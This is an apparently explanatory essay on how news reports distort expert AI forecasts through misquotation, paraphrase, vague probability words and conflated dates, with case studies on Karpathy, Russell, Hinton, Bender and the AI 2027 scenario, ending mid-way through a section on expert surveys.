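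Jokes are harder to catch, because many transcripts don't record laughter. A well-documented example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court libel case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Janet Malcolm had interviewed Jeffrey Masson for The New Yorker. Masson was a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, and she quoted him as planning to turn the London house of Freud's daughter into a centre of scholarship that would also be "a place of sex, women, fun".

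In its opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court compares this quotation with the tape. Masson does talk about having "great parties" at the house and passing women on to a fellow analyst, but he is laughing and telling a story about how well the two men got on. In the passage that most resembles Malcolm's quotation, he talks about Freud's "priceless" library. The justices found this quotation a closer question than some of the others, but they couldn't rule that the two versions meant the same thing.

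### What editors and courts require

News agencies have stricter rules than the courts. The Associated Press tells its reporters not to alter quotations, even to correct grammar. Reuters lets its reporters delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, but warns that selective quotation can be unbalanced. It also asks them to describe a smile or a wink that affects the meaning. Everyday practice is looser. Goodale, a media lawyer, wrote in the New York Law Journal that most journalists change quotations "a great deal of the time", and without ill will.

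Masson sued over six quotations, none of which matched anything in more than 40 hours of recordings. He argued that any deliberate change beyond fixing grammar or syntax should count as a falsehood. The Court disagreed, because reporters have to tidy up speech and often work from notes. It held that a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning". The opinion also cites a more practical version of the test, which is whether the printed words would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth.

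But the Court refused to protect a quotation just because it was a rational interpretation of what someone had said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words, and a writer who wants to interpret can leave the marks out. Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, would have gone further and treated knowingly putting false words in quotation marks as enough to show a knowing falsehood. He complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much".

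The majority found that five of the six quotations differed materially, or might have, from what Masson said. The exception was about his middle name. Malcolm quoted him as saying he chose it because "it sounded better", but he had told her that he "just liked it".

The quotation most relevant to AI forecasts was damaging mainly because of what Malcolm cut. Kurt Eissler, the head of the Archives, had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. Eissler said this was the honourable thing to do, and that Masson would save face and might even get his job back in a few years. "Well, he had the wrong man," Masson told Malcolm. She kept Eissler's appeal to honour but cut the benefits he had held out, so Masson seemed to be boasting that he wasn't honourable, when he had also been turning down an inducement. A lower court had treated the cut as a matter of editorial judgement, but the Supreme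 Court found the difference material.

Masson still lost. Malcolm denied inventing anything and said she hadn't recorded all of their conversations. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm hadn't been reckless enough for libel.

A quotation can satisfy both the law and the rule against altering words and still mislead. The Court acknowledged that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning". For example, a reporter who prints only Huang's words "I think we've achieved AGI" quotes him exactly but leaves out the definition of AGI, which was in Fridman's question. Libel law doesn't help here because it protects the speaker's reputation, and sounding bold about AI does little harm to a chip seller's. A public figure whose reputation did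 suffer would still have to prove that the writer knew the report was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Misled readers have no claim.

### A fair quotation of a wrong forecast

Sometimes a forecast is wrong even though the press quoted it accurately. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) shows that Business Insider printed both statements with their hedges. Fortune (2025) also kept the "may" and explained that programmers would still have to set goals and conditions, at least for a while.

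Amodei's 90% forecast came due in September 2025 and failed. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Readers disagree about whose code Amodei meant. He introduced the forecast with the words "we are finding", which some people take as a reference to Anthropic, while Fortune took him to mean everyone's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used the more generous reading and counted only Anthropic's code. Seven months after the forecast, it still concluded that AI was probably not writing 90% of that code.

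Amodei was wrong about what he thought would happen within six months, but much closer in his more cautious forecast of what might happen within 12. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, put the share of AI-generated code across the company at "pretty much 100%", as Fortune (2026) reported. The blogger behind Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's words for a year, expecting to laugh at them, but by then he thought AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code, and probably more. If a report leaves out the "may", readers can't see that Amodei was more cautious about the 12-month forecast.

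Shibu (2025) dropped it and reported that Amodei predicted AI would write "every line of code within the next year". *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, an article from September 2025, took two words, "essentially all", from Amodei's 12-month forecast and attached them to a prediction for "just three months". The article was right that his 90% forecast had failed, and it could have made that case by quoting him accurately.

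## Checking a paraphrase and the views it attributes to an expert

A reader can check a quotation by searching the transcript for it, but this doesn't work for a paraphrase. A paraphrase may condense ten minutes of talk into one clause, and several quite different wordings could all be fair. It can also be hard to tell where the expert's view stops and the reporter's begins.

To check a paraphrase, a reader compares its meaning with that of the passage it seems to come from. The reader can note six parts of the forecast as the expert gave them, and then as the article gives them: speaker, milestone, predicted date, probability, conditions and the day of the forecast. If the article also gives the expert a belief, a motive or a change of mind, the reader can look for the sentence in which the expert expressed it, though sometimes there isn't one.

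These invented examples show the most common changes.

| Change | What the expert said | What the article says |
|---|---|---|
| "Could" becomes "will" | "AI could match human researchers by 2030." | AI will match human researchers by 2030, according to an expert. |
| A scenario becomes a prediction | "Suppose AI took over AI research in 2028." | An expert predicts that AI will take over AI research in 2028. |
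| A long-term concern becomes an imminent danger | "The risk may be 30 years away, but we should start work now." | An expert says the danger from AI is imminent. |
| One expert becomes "experts" | "My own guess is 2032." | Experts expect AGI in 2032. |
| "Admits" adds a concession | "My date is uncertain, as I've always said." | An expert admits that the date is uncertain. |
| "Warns" adds a threat | "I expect AI to write most software by 2028." | An expert warns that AI will write most software by 2028. |
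| "Backtracks" adds a retreat | "New data moved my median from 2029 to 2031." | An expert backtracks on AGI. |

### Russell at Davos

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, complains about one such story in his book *Human Compatible*. At the 2015 World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. According to Dihal's review of the book, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), Russell loosely estimated that it would come within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was "strictly off the record". Russell writes that less than two hours later, *The Daily Telegraph* published an article citing his remarks, "complete with images of rampaging Terminator robots".

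An interview with Russell in the NZ Herald puts a child's lifetime at 70 or 80 years, so his estimate that superintelligence will arrive within that time would still be right if it arrived in the 2080s. Pictures of killer robots suggest something sooner and more violent, even if every sentence beneath them is accurate.

Russell's other complaint is about confidentiality. He said he was speaking under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. The newspaper could reasonably argue that a leading researcher's date for superintelligence is important enough to publish, but that doesn't justify naming him or including the robots.

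*Youth Time*, a small magazine, gave a cruder version of Russell's views, reporting from Davos that he had predicted AI robots "will overtake humans during the near future". This may be a different remark, because Russell also spoke in public there. The programme for the World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015) lists him on a panel that was on the record and webcast live. Anyone checking a conference remark should first find out which session it came from.

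A paraphrase can easily turn a distant risk into an imminent one, because people who worry about distant risks often call for action now. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell's point that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The work would be urgent even though the collision was decades away, and a hurried reporter could easily write that the collision itself was imminent.

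This mistake is harder to make when a text sorts dangers by date. A question-and-answer article from the World Economic Forum (2015) puts autonomous weapons in the near term and job losses in the medium term. It describes the questions raised by human-level AI as "further off", after several breakthroughs that nobody can predict. A paraphrase that kept only "AI experts fear for humanity" would leave out this timing.

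Reporters can also attribute someone else's view to an expert. In a later interview with The Daily Telegraph, Russell said he thought superintelligence still needed "at least half a dozen significant steps", and that he knew serious researchers "who say we only have five years". The newspaper attributed the five years correctly, but then remarked that this was "Not long to cobble together safeguards", as if five years were the deadline. In The Spectator's *The godfather of AI*, Geoffrey Hinton's "maybe 20 years, maybe five years" describes what "many people think", so a careful writer wouldn't present it simply as his own forecast.

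The NZ Herald interview lists Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", Stephen Hawking's fear for the human race and monthly predictions of mass unemployment, then says that Russell "essentially, agrees with all of it". This attributes at least three views to him, and a reader would need to check each one separately.

A plural such as "experts" can hide how many people hold a view. In November 2026 the military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline quotes one person but attributes the forecast to an unknown number of experts. Some experts did think this, but the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a far later date for AGI that spring, so "some experts" would have been safer.

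### What Karpathy thought would take a decade

Many outlets paraphrased an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the transcript is public. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked why Karpathy expected a "decade of agents", AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, and not a year of them. Karpathy replied that some early agents were "extremely impressive" and that he used them daily, but he was thinking of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern". He said agents couldn't yet do such a person's work, partly because they didn't remember what people told them, and he thought it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues".

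Karpathy's milestone was therefore an agent that could fill a job. Willison (2025), a programmer, saw at once that Karpathy was using a different definition of an agent from his own, and said so in a post also called *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Only the day before, Willison had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents.

Other writers left out the definition. The headline of Coacci (2025), *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, says agents will take a decade "before they even work", although the opening paragraph mentions that Karpathy uses them. A Business Insider story, reposted as *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade* (2025), changes the subject of his words "will take about a decade" to "Functional AI agents". But Karpathy did say that agents "just don't work", and both articles print the full sentence about the decade.

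ITPro's *'It's slop'* went further. It told readers that "your jobs are safe, at least for now" and attributed to Karpathy the view that agents wouldn't take jobs any time soon. In the exchange it quotes, he was listing technical faults. The conclusion about jobs is ITPro's own. It is a sensible guess, but an agent that can do only a third of an employee's work might still let a company employ fewer people.

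The milestone also changed from agents to AGI. In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) wrote that Karpathy thought AGI "remains at least a decade away". Patel had already put AGI in the title of the episode, so the new milestone was not Roytburg's fault. Karpathy accepted it too, replying on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". "At least" is harder to defend, because he had told Patel that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me", and an average leaves room for earlier dates as well as later ones.

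In the same reply, Karpathy called his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than what people would hear at a San Francisco "AI house party" or on Twitter, but "quite optimistic" compared with those of "AI deniers and skeptics". Business Insider printed both comparisons. Roytburg changed the first to a comparison with "many public predictions" and left out the second. But Karpathy's partygoers were an extreme group. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, invited readers to "do the math": if ten years is 5 to 10 times as long as the partygoers' timelines, they expect AGI in one or two years.

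The word "slop" appeared in many reports. Karpathy used it when discussing why AI coding tools had been little help with an unusual program he was writing. He thought the industry was pretending that the tools were amazing when their work was "slop". Moments later he added, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work." Roytburg included that remark, but further down. Understanding AI paraphrased the whole interview fairly in one sentence, describing Karpathy's "palpable frustration with both extremes in the AI debate".

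Much of the coverage treated the interview as bad news for AI, so readers could easily miss how bold the forecast was. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, on how strange it was that predicting AGI in a decade now counted as the "anti hype" position.

### Verbs, motives and changes of mind

"Said" is a neutral reporting verb. "Admits" implies that the speaker would have preferred to keep quiet, and "backtracks" implies that the speaker has given up an earlier position. A reader can test such a verb by replacing it with "said" and checking whether the rest of the article supports the implication it added.

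In 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin wrote that Karpathy "completely reversed his view" of agents within two months, going from "slop" to "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". There is good evidence that Karpathy changed his mind about coding. In October 2025 he wrote much of his own code and called autocomplete his "sweet spot". The following March he said he hadn't written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). But "completely" is too strong, because in October he was already using agents every day and found some impressive. His later remarks also don't give a new date for an agent that can do an employee's job, so they don't show that he withdrew the ten-year forecast.

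Motives are even harder to check. For example, after *The New York Times* broke the news on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had left Google, he objected on Twitter that its reporter, Cade Metz, "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) prints the whole tweet.

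The Times has a reasonable defence. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, reproduces a news summary posted on Twitter, according to which Hinton quit so he could "freely speak out about the risks posed by AI". That is almost exactly the reason he gave. Fortune (2023) reports that he also told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. Even an accurate account could have left the impression he disliked, because quitting a company to speak freely suggests a complaint about it.

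Readers who believed Hinton left Google to criticize it might have taken his fears as inside information about the company's conduct, when they were about AI in general.

Reports of Hinton's correction used verbs that gave opposite impressions of whether the Times was right. CNN wrote that he "confirmed" he had left to speak out about the dangers, while Hypebeast wrote that he did "refute" parts of the Times report. CNN also explained that he hadn't left to criticize Google, so its readers got both parts of his correction. "Refute" is too strong because it means "disprove", and Hinton only disputed an implication of the report.

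The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, makes a more serious complaint in *Correcting the Record* (2024), about a BBC article on AI recipes for which Pádraig Belton interviewed her. She told Belton that chatbots produce likely sequences of words from text that other people wrote, and described how an engineer might build a separate program to suggest recipes using a database of ingredients. The BBC reported that she "does concede" that "more sophisticated AI" might one day help people create recipes.

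"I concede nothing of the sort," Bender replied. The verb "concede" made her seem to give ground in an argument, and the rest of the BBC's sentence attributed to her a forecast that she denies making. The article also changed a direct quotation. Bender spoke of needing "a well-defined research question", and the BBC added "[to give the AI]". She says she meant the question an engineer would be trying to answer.

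In the BBC's defense, Bender had described software that could help with recipes, and many readers would call that AI. The article also kept her point about chatbots taking other people's work, and she was grateful that it did. A misunderstanding seems more likely than malice, and Bender acknowledges that an editor may have been responsible. Her screenshots show what the BBC published, but the evidence for what she said in the interview is her own account. If her account is right, a fair paraphrase would have been just as short: "Bender said an engineer could build a program to suggest recipes from a database of ingredients."

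### Words for probability

A reporter who turns a number into a word can mislead readers without meaning to. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

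Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, later adopted its own scale. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

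Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) by showing people sentences from an IPCC report and asking what probabilities the words conveyed. They repeated the study in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). For phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely", readers tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

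These experiments were about climate, but there is little reason to expect readers to do better with AI forecasts. When Lifland and colleagues wrote that their AI-researcher milestone would "likely" arrive in 2027, Kent would have read that as 63–87%, while on the IPCC's scale it means 66% or more. Even if a reporter faithfully repeats "likely", readers will come away with different numbers, so the reporter should print the forecaster's number when there is one.

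"May" is even vaguer. Kent grouped it with "might" and "could" as words that express mere possibility without giving odds. The phrase "may arrive as soon as next year" in the Defense One headline would be accurate whether an expert gave superintelligence a 5% or a 60% chance of arriving in 2027.

"Plausible" describes a story that could happen and has no obvious mistake in it, but it doesn't really express a probability. Patel separated the two ideas when he asked Karpathy about a theory of how AI might learn to remember. He first asked whether it was "plausible", then "How likely is that to happen?"

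The difference between calling something plausible and predicting it is especially important for scenarios, because added details make a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes over AI research in 2028 and, if it does, a 50% chance that a rival country steals the system. The chance of both is 15%. An expert can call that scenario plausible and still think it probably won't happen, so the paraphrase "expert predicts AI theft in 2028" would be wrong.

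### Why reporters paraphrase

Reporters have to paraphrase. Karpathy's interview lasts nearly two and a half hours, and some of it would mean nothing to most readers. He explains, for example, that he avoided a "Distributed Data Parallel container" and wrote his own routine to "synchronize gradients", but that the AI models kept trying to bring the container back. A reporter could write that the models kept trying to replace a part he had built himself with the standard version. This leaves out the engineering detail but keeps his point, and is much more useful to a general reader than the quotation.

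Many researchers accept that journalists reword their findings. For *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020) interviewed 12 researchers who study how people use computers. Participants generally thought that journalists "write more engagingly than scientists" and would attract more readers. One was amused when a minor finding, that children wanted their parents to ask before posting about them, became "Kids Wish Parents Would Shut the Hell Up on Social Media". The researcher thought this was "technically true" and didn't mind.

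But all 12 had concerns about at least one report of their work. In the worst example, a journalist named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder after the researcher had told him that it wasn't. (The interviews give only the researchers' side, since Smith and colleagues didn't question any journalists.)

To be brief and clear, a reporter can cut repetition, explain jargon, combine answers on the same point and leave out details that don't affect the forecast. Some loss of precision is also acceptable, such as writing "about a decade" for a long answer about intuition and past predictions. But brevity and clarity don't justify changing "could" to "will", which barely shortens the sentence, or giving an expert a motive when "said" would do.

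## Checking dates and probabilities: the coverage of AI 2027

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had pushed back his forecast of world-changing AI from 2027 to 2034. Both years came from his group, the AI Futures Project, but they were forecasts of different things. Kokotajlo had thought 2027 the most likely year for AI to take over coding and set off an intelligence explosion. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, and it came from a computer model using a colleague's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

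### What the authors believed in April 2025

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future told in dated chapters. In the story, AI becomes good enough to replace software engineers in early 2027. It then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year. In one of the two endings, companies and governments keep racing and AI kills everyone in 2030. The other ending is more hopeful.

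Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", so it was reasonable to treat it as a forecast. But they warned that being so concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". Both Kokotajlo and Lifland also had medians for AGI later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031.

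Alexander explained this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which presumably means he saw about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

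Many readers probably never saw that post. The scenario's website had almost a million visitors in the first few weeks, according to a round-up by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and interviewers were soon asking about 2027. The New York Times ran one interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat asks about the early stages of the forecast, and Kokotajlo breaks in with a disclaimer that it would "probably be more like 2028 instead of 2027, actually". In his next answer he says "we predict" that AI will be able to automate software engineering "in early 2027". He was describing the scenario, but a reporter could have quoted either remark accurately.

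### The January 2026 stories

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He added that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 31 December the group released a new forecasting model, with a website where visitors could change the assumptions. The January stories drew on both the post and the new model.

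The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's story, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story was fairly careful about the old forecast, explaining that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It then reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, and that 2034 was the new horizon for superintelligence. Next it quoted Kokotajlo's post on X, but stopped at "a bit longer still" and left out "around 2030". That was the only date he had given for his own view, and it would have looked odd beside 2034.

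The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* did include "around 2030", along with "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. A three-year delay from 2027 gives 2030, not 2034, so a careful reader could have worked out that the figures described more than one milestone, but the article doesn't explain this. It also presents Kokotajlo's post as an explanation of the December revision, although he wrote it in November.

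The rest of The Independent's headline, "expert warns in 'doom timeline'", suggests that the warning about humanity's last technology came from the forecasters, but it came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the newspaper that he disagreed with the AI 2027 timeline. He said AI could be the last technology if "we don't figure out how to make the system safe" (he also mentioned alignment), and he called the likelihood "an open question".

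The worst version, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026), in the business magazine Inc., opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted "the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, the world ends in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030. The article seems to be a rewrite of the Guardian's, because it uses the same remarks by the risk expert Malcolm Murray and the AI critic Gary Marcus. If so, the rewrite dropped the Guardian's "most likely" and its mention of longer timelines.

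Small slips can also move a date by years. The Guardian gave "mid-2030" for the end of humanity in the darker ending. TechCentral.ie changed this to "the mid-2030s" in its retelling.

Several headlines changed the milestone to human extinction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) refers to "the Timeline for Humanity's End" in the line beneath its headline. The AI Futures Project lists the Daily Mirror's headline as "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". Yet the Guardian and The Independent both reported that the new forecast had no date for human extinction.

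### The authors' complaints

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction that names the Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post, and makes three complaints.

One criticism is that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. This is plainly true of Inc, but it seems harsh on the Guardian, at least in the version that the Irish Examiner ran, which mentions both the "most likely" guess and the authors who gave later dates.

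Another complaint is about statistics. Every outlet except Inc compared the old mode with a date that the new model gave with every assumption set to its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. Either comparison can show a delay where there was none.

A model run with median assumptions doesn't necessarily give the median date, either. Suppose a project has two steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each step is two years, so a run with median assumptions finishes in four. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. The AI Futures Project warns that this kind of gap can be significant in its own model.

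The remaining complaint is that the same four outlets attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The new website first showed visitors dates based on Lifland's assumptions. A note in the top left corner explained this, but a reporter looking for the latest view of Kokotajlo, the well-known lead author, could easily have missed it. The Guardian's "early 2030s" for autonomous coding fits Lifland's median, which was early 2032, whereas Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

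Put together, the reported move from 2027 to 2034 fails four checks:

| Check | 2027 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person? | Kokotajlo | Lifland's assumptions |
| Same milestone? | AI takes over coding and starts an intelligence explosion | Superintelligence |
| Same statistic? | Mode | One run with median assumptions |
| Same type of number? | Overall judgement | Model output |

The type of number is the easiest detail to overlook. Forecasters often disagree with their own models, usually because they think the model leaves something out. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best engineers, but Lifland's own median was 2030. He suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found, and the group later had to correct it. A report that says an expert "expects" a model's date may therefore be wrong even if it names the right expert.

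### How far the forecasts moved

The correction includes both men's median forecasts for AGI, which reflect their overall judgement. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

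The changes are approximate because a forecast that gives only a year could mean any point in that year. The authors use the middle of the year, so they measure Kokotajlo's change from mid-2028 to the end of 2030. The seven-year figure is nearly three times his actual change and twice Lifland's.

Still, the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Both men's dates had moved by more than the nine months since they published, so they now expected a longer wait for AGI than they had then. A headline such as "AI 2027 author now expects AGI around 2030, two or three years later than before" would have been accurate and newsworthy.

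Whether a forecast appears to have moved earlier or later also depends on the starting date. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Over the longer period, both men had moved their dates earlier by decades, so a reporter could truthfully describe a shift in either direction. A fair account gives the starting date and doesn't choose it to make the story more dramatic.

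Even the figures in this history aren't fully comparable. The group worked out the 2070 and 2050 figures from Kokotajlo's estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the figure for late 2020 was originally a forecast of a "point of no return". Those entries are precise enough to show a shift of decades, but not to establish an exact year.

### How the blame divides

Critics had a good case against the authors well before the January stories. After Kokotajlo's November post, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that national policy was based on a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled. The complaint is understandable, because when a group puts a year in a scenario's title, dates its chapters and calls it a best guess, most people will conclude that the group expects these things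 to happen that year.

Marcus also overstated the change. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that "we probably won't see AGI this decade". That is only just true, because a median around 2030 puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 slightly below half. Marcus also stated flatly that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but Kokotajlo's median doesn't support that certainty.

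The authors have described their aim in different ways, which has probably made the scenario harder to report accurately. On the website, they give their aim as predictive accuracy. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said they had wanted a scenario that played events all the way through "in a way that feels plausible to us", which is a much lower standard.

The team ran a survey to choose the title. Kokotajlo had for a time preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which doesn't include a date. Lifland later accepted that it would probably have been reasonable to push for dates between his own and Kokotajlo's.

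The AI Futures Project calls the comparison of old modes with new medians "wrong, but tricky", conceding that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

The authors therefore deserve most of the blame for the belief that they expected AGI in 2027. They had corrected it in a launch post and in interviews, but those caveats couldn't do much against a title that appears everywhere. The reporters deserve most of the blame for the seven-year delay. By January, the scenario's front page had carried a note for two months saying that 2027 was the mode and that the medians were "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's post gave his current date, and the model's website named Lifland. Neither the Guardian nor The Independent quotes anything from Kokotajlo except that post, so they may not have asked him. The authors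 bear no responsibility for Inc's April 2027 date for the end of the world.

### The forecast after January

Neither The Independent's story nor the Irish Examiner's copy of the Guardian story shows any change in response to the correction.

On 2 April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029 and Lifland's at around mid-2033. Since the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median had moved 2.5 years later and Lifland's 3.5 years later. The update reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's delay and nearly half of Lifland's.

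Their reasons were mainly about coding. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, and this length had been doubling faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to handle before it could replace a company's engineers, from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at the new rate that change alone would bring the date forward by roughly six months.

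FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had studied the group's models, made a much better comparison than the January stories by following one milestone, the superhuman coder, through all three dates. It found that the authors drifted towards its own more cautious forecast during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then "snapped back" in early 2026. The comparison may still mix two similar milestones, because the April update gives dates for an "automated coder", which the authors consider slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder.

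*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, moved the dates slightly earlier again and introduced a method that readers can check with a calculator. The authors estimate how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put this at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thought that AI would be ready to replace the engineers once the figure reached about 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028.

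The same update shows again why a model's output should be labeled as such. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident and set his own forecast at 60%.

The August update also changed the condition behind the forecasts, which matters more for anyone comparing dates. The authors admitted that they hadn't been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had allowed for it while others hadn't. From then on, all their forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. A date can move earlier for that reason alone, so the list of checks should also include whether the forecasts assume the same condition.

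Voss's October article reflected none of this. It reported that Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. The January stories had kept 2034 as a date for superintelligence, but Voss applied it to AGI and called both years medians, although Kokotajlo's AGI medians were 2028 and December 2030. The article dates the revision to January, but its present-tense headline makes the revision sound new.

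The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, also has a year in its title, but it describes what the authors think people should do. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that it is "not a prediction of what will happen". A reporter who assumes that it works like *AI 2027* could easily write that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence only in 2040.

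## Checking reports of expert surveys

A survey result such as "5%" looks hard to misreport, since a reporter can simply copy the number. But its meaning depends on details that short articles tend to leave out. These checks cover most of them:

1. Find out whom the organisers asked and how they chose them.
2. Find out how many people answered this particular question, which may be far fewer than took the survey.
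3. Read the exact wording, including anything the respondents had to assume.
4. Identify the statistic. It could be a mean, a median, or the share of people who gave an answer above some threshold.
5. Compare the headline with the question. Some headlines answer a question that nobody asked.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The question was adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 5% among the researchers and around 50% among the audience before the event began. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an event about AI risk are already worried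 about it.

### Etzioni's survey of AI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that awards the title for a long record of important work. The survey's one question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows who received the survey, 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the percentage who chose each answer, so readers can calculate the number of people.

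| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
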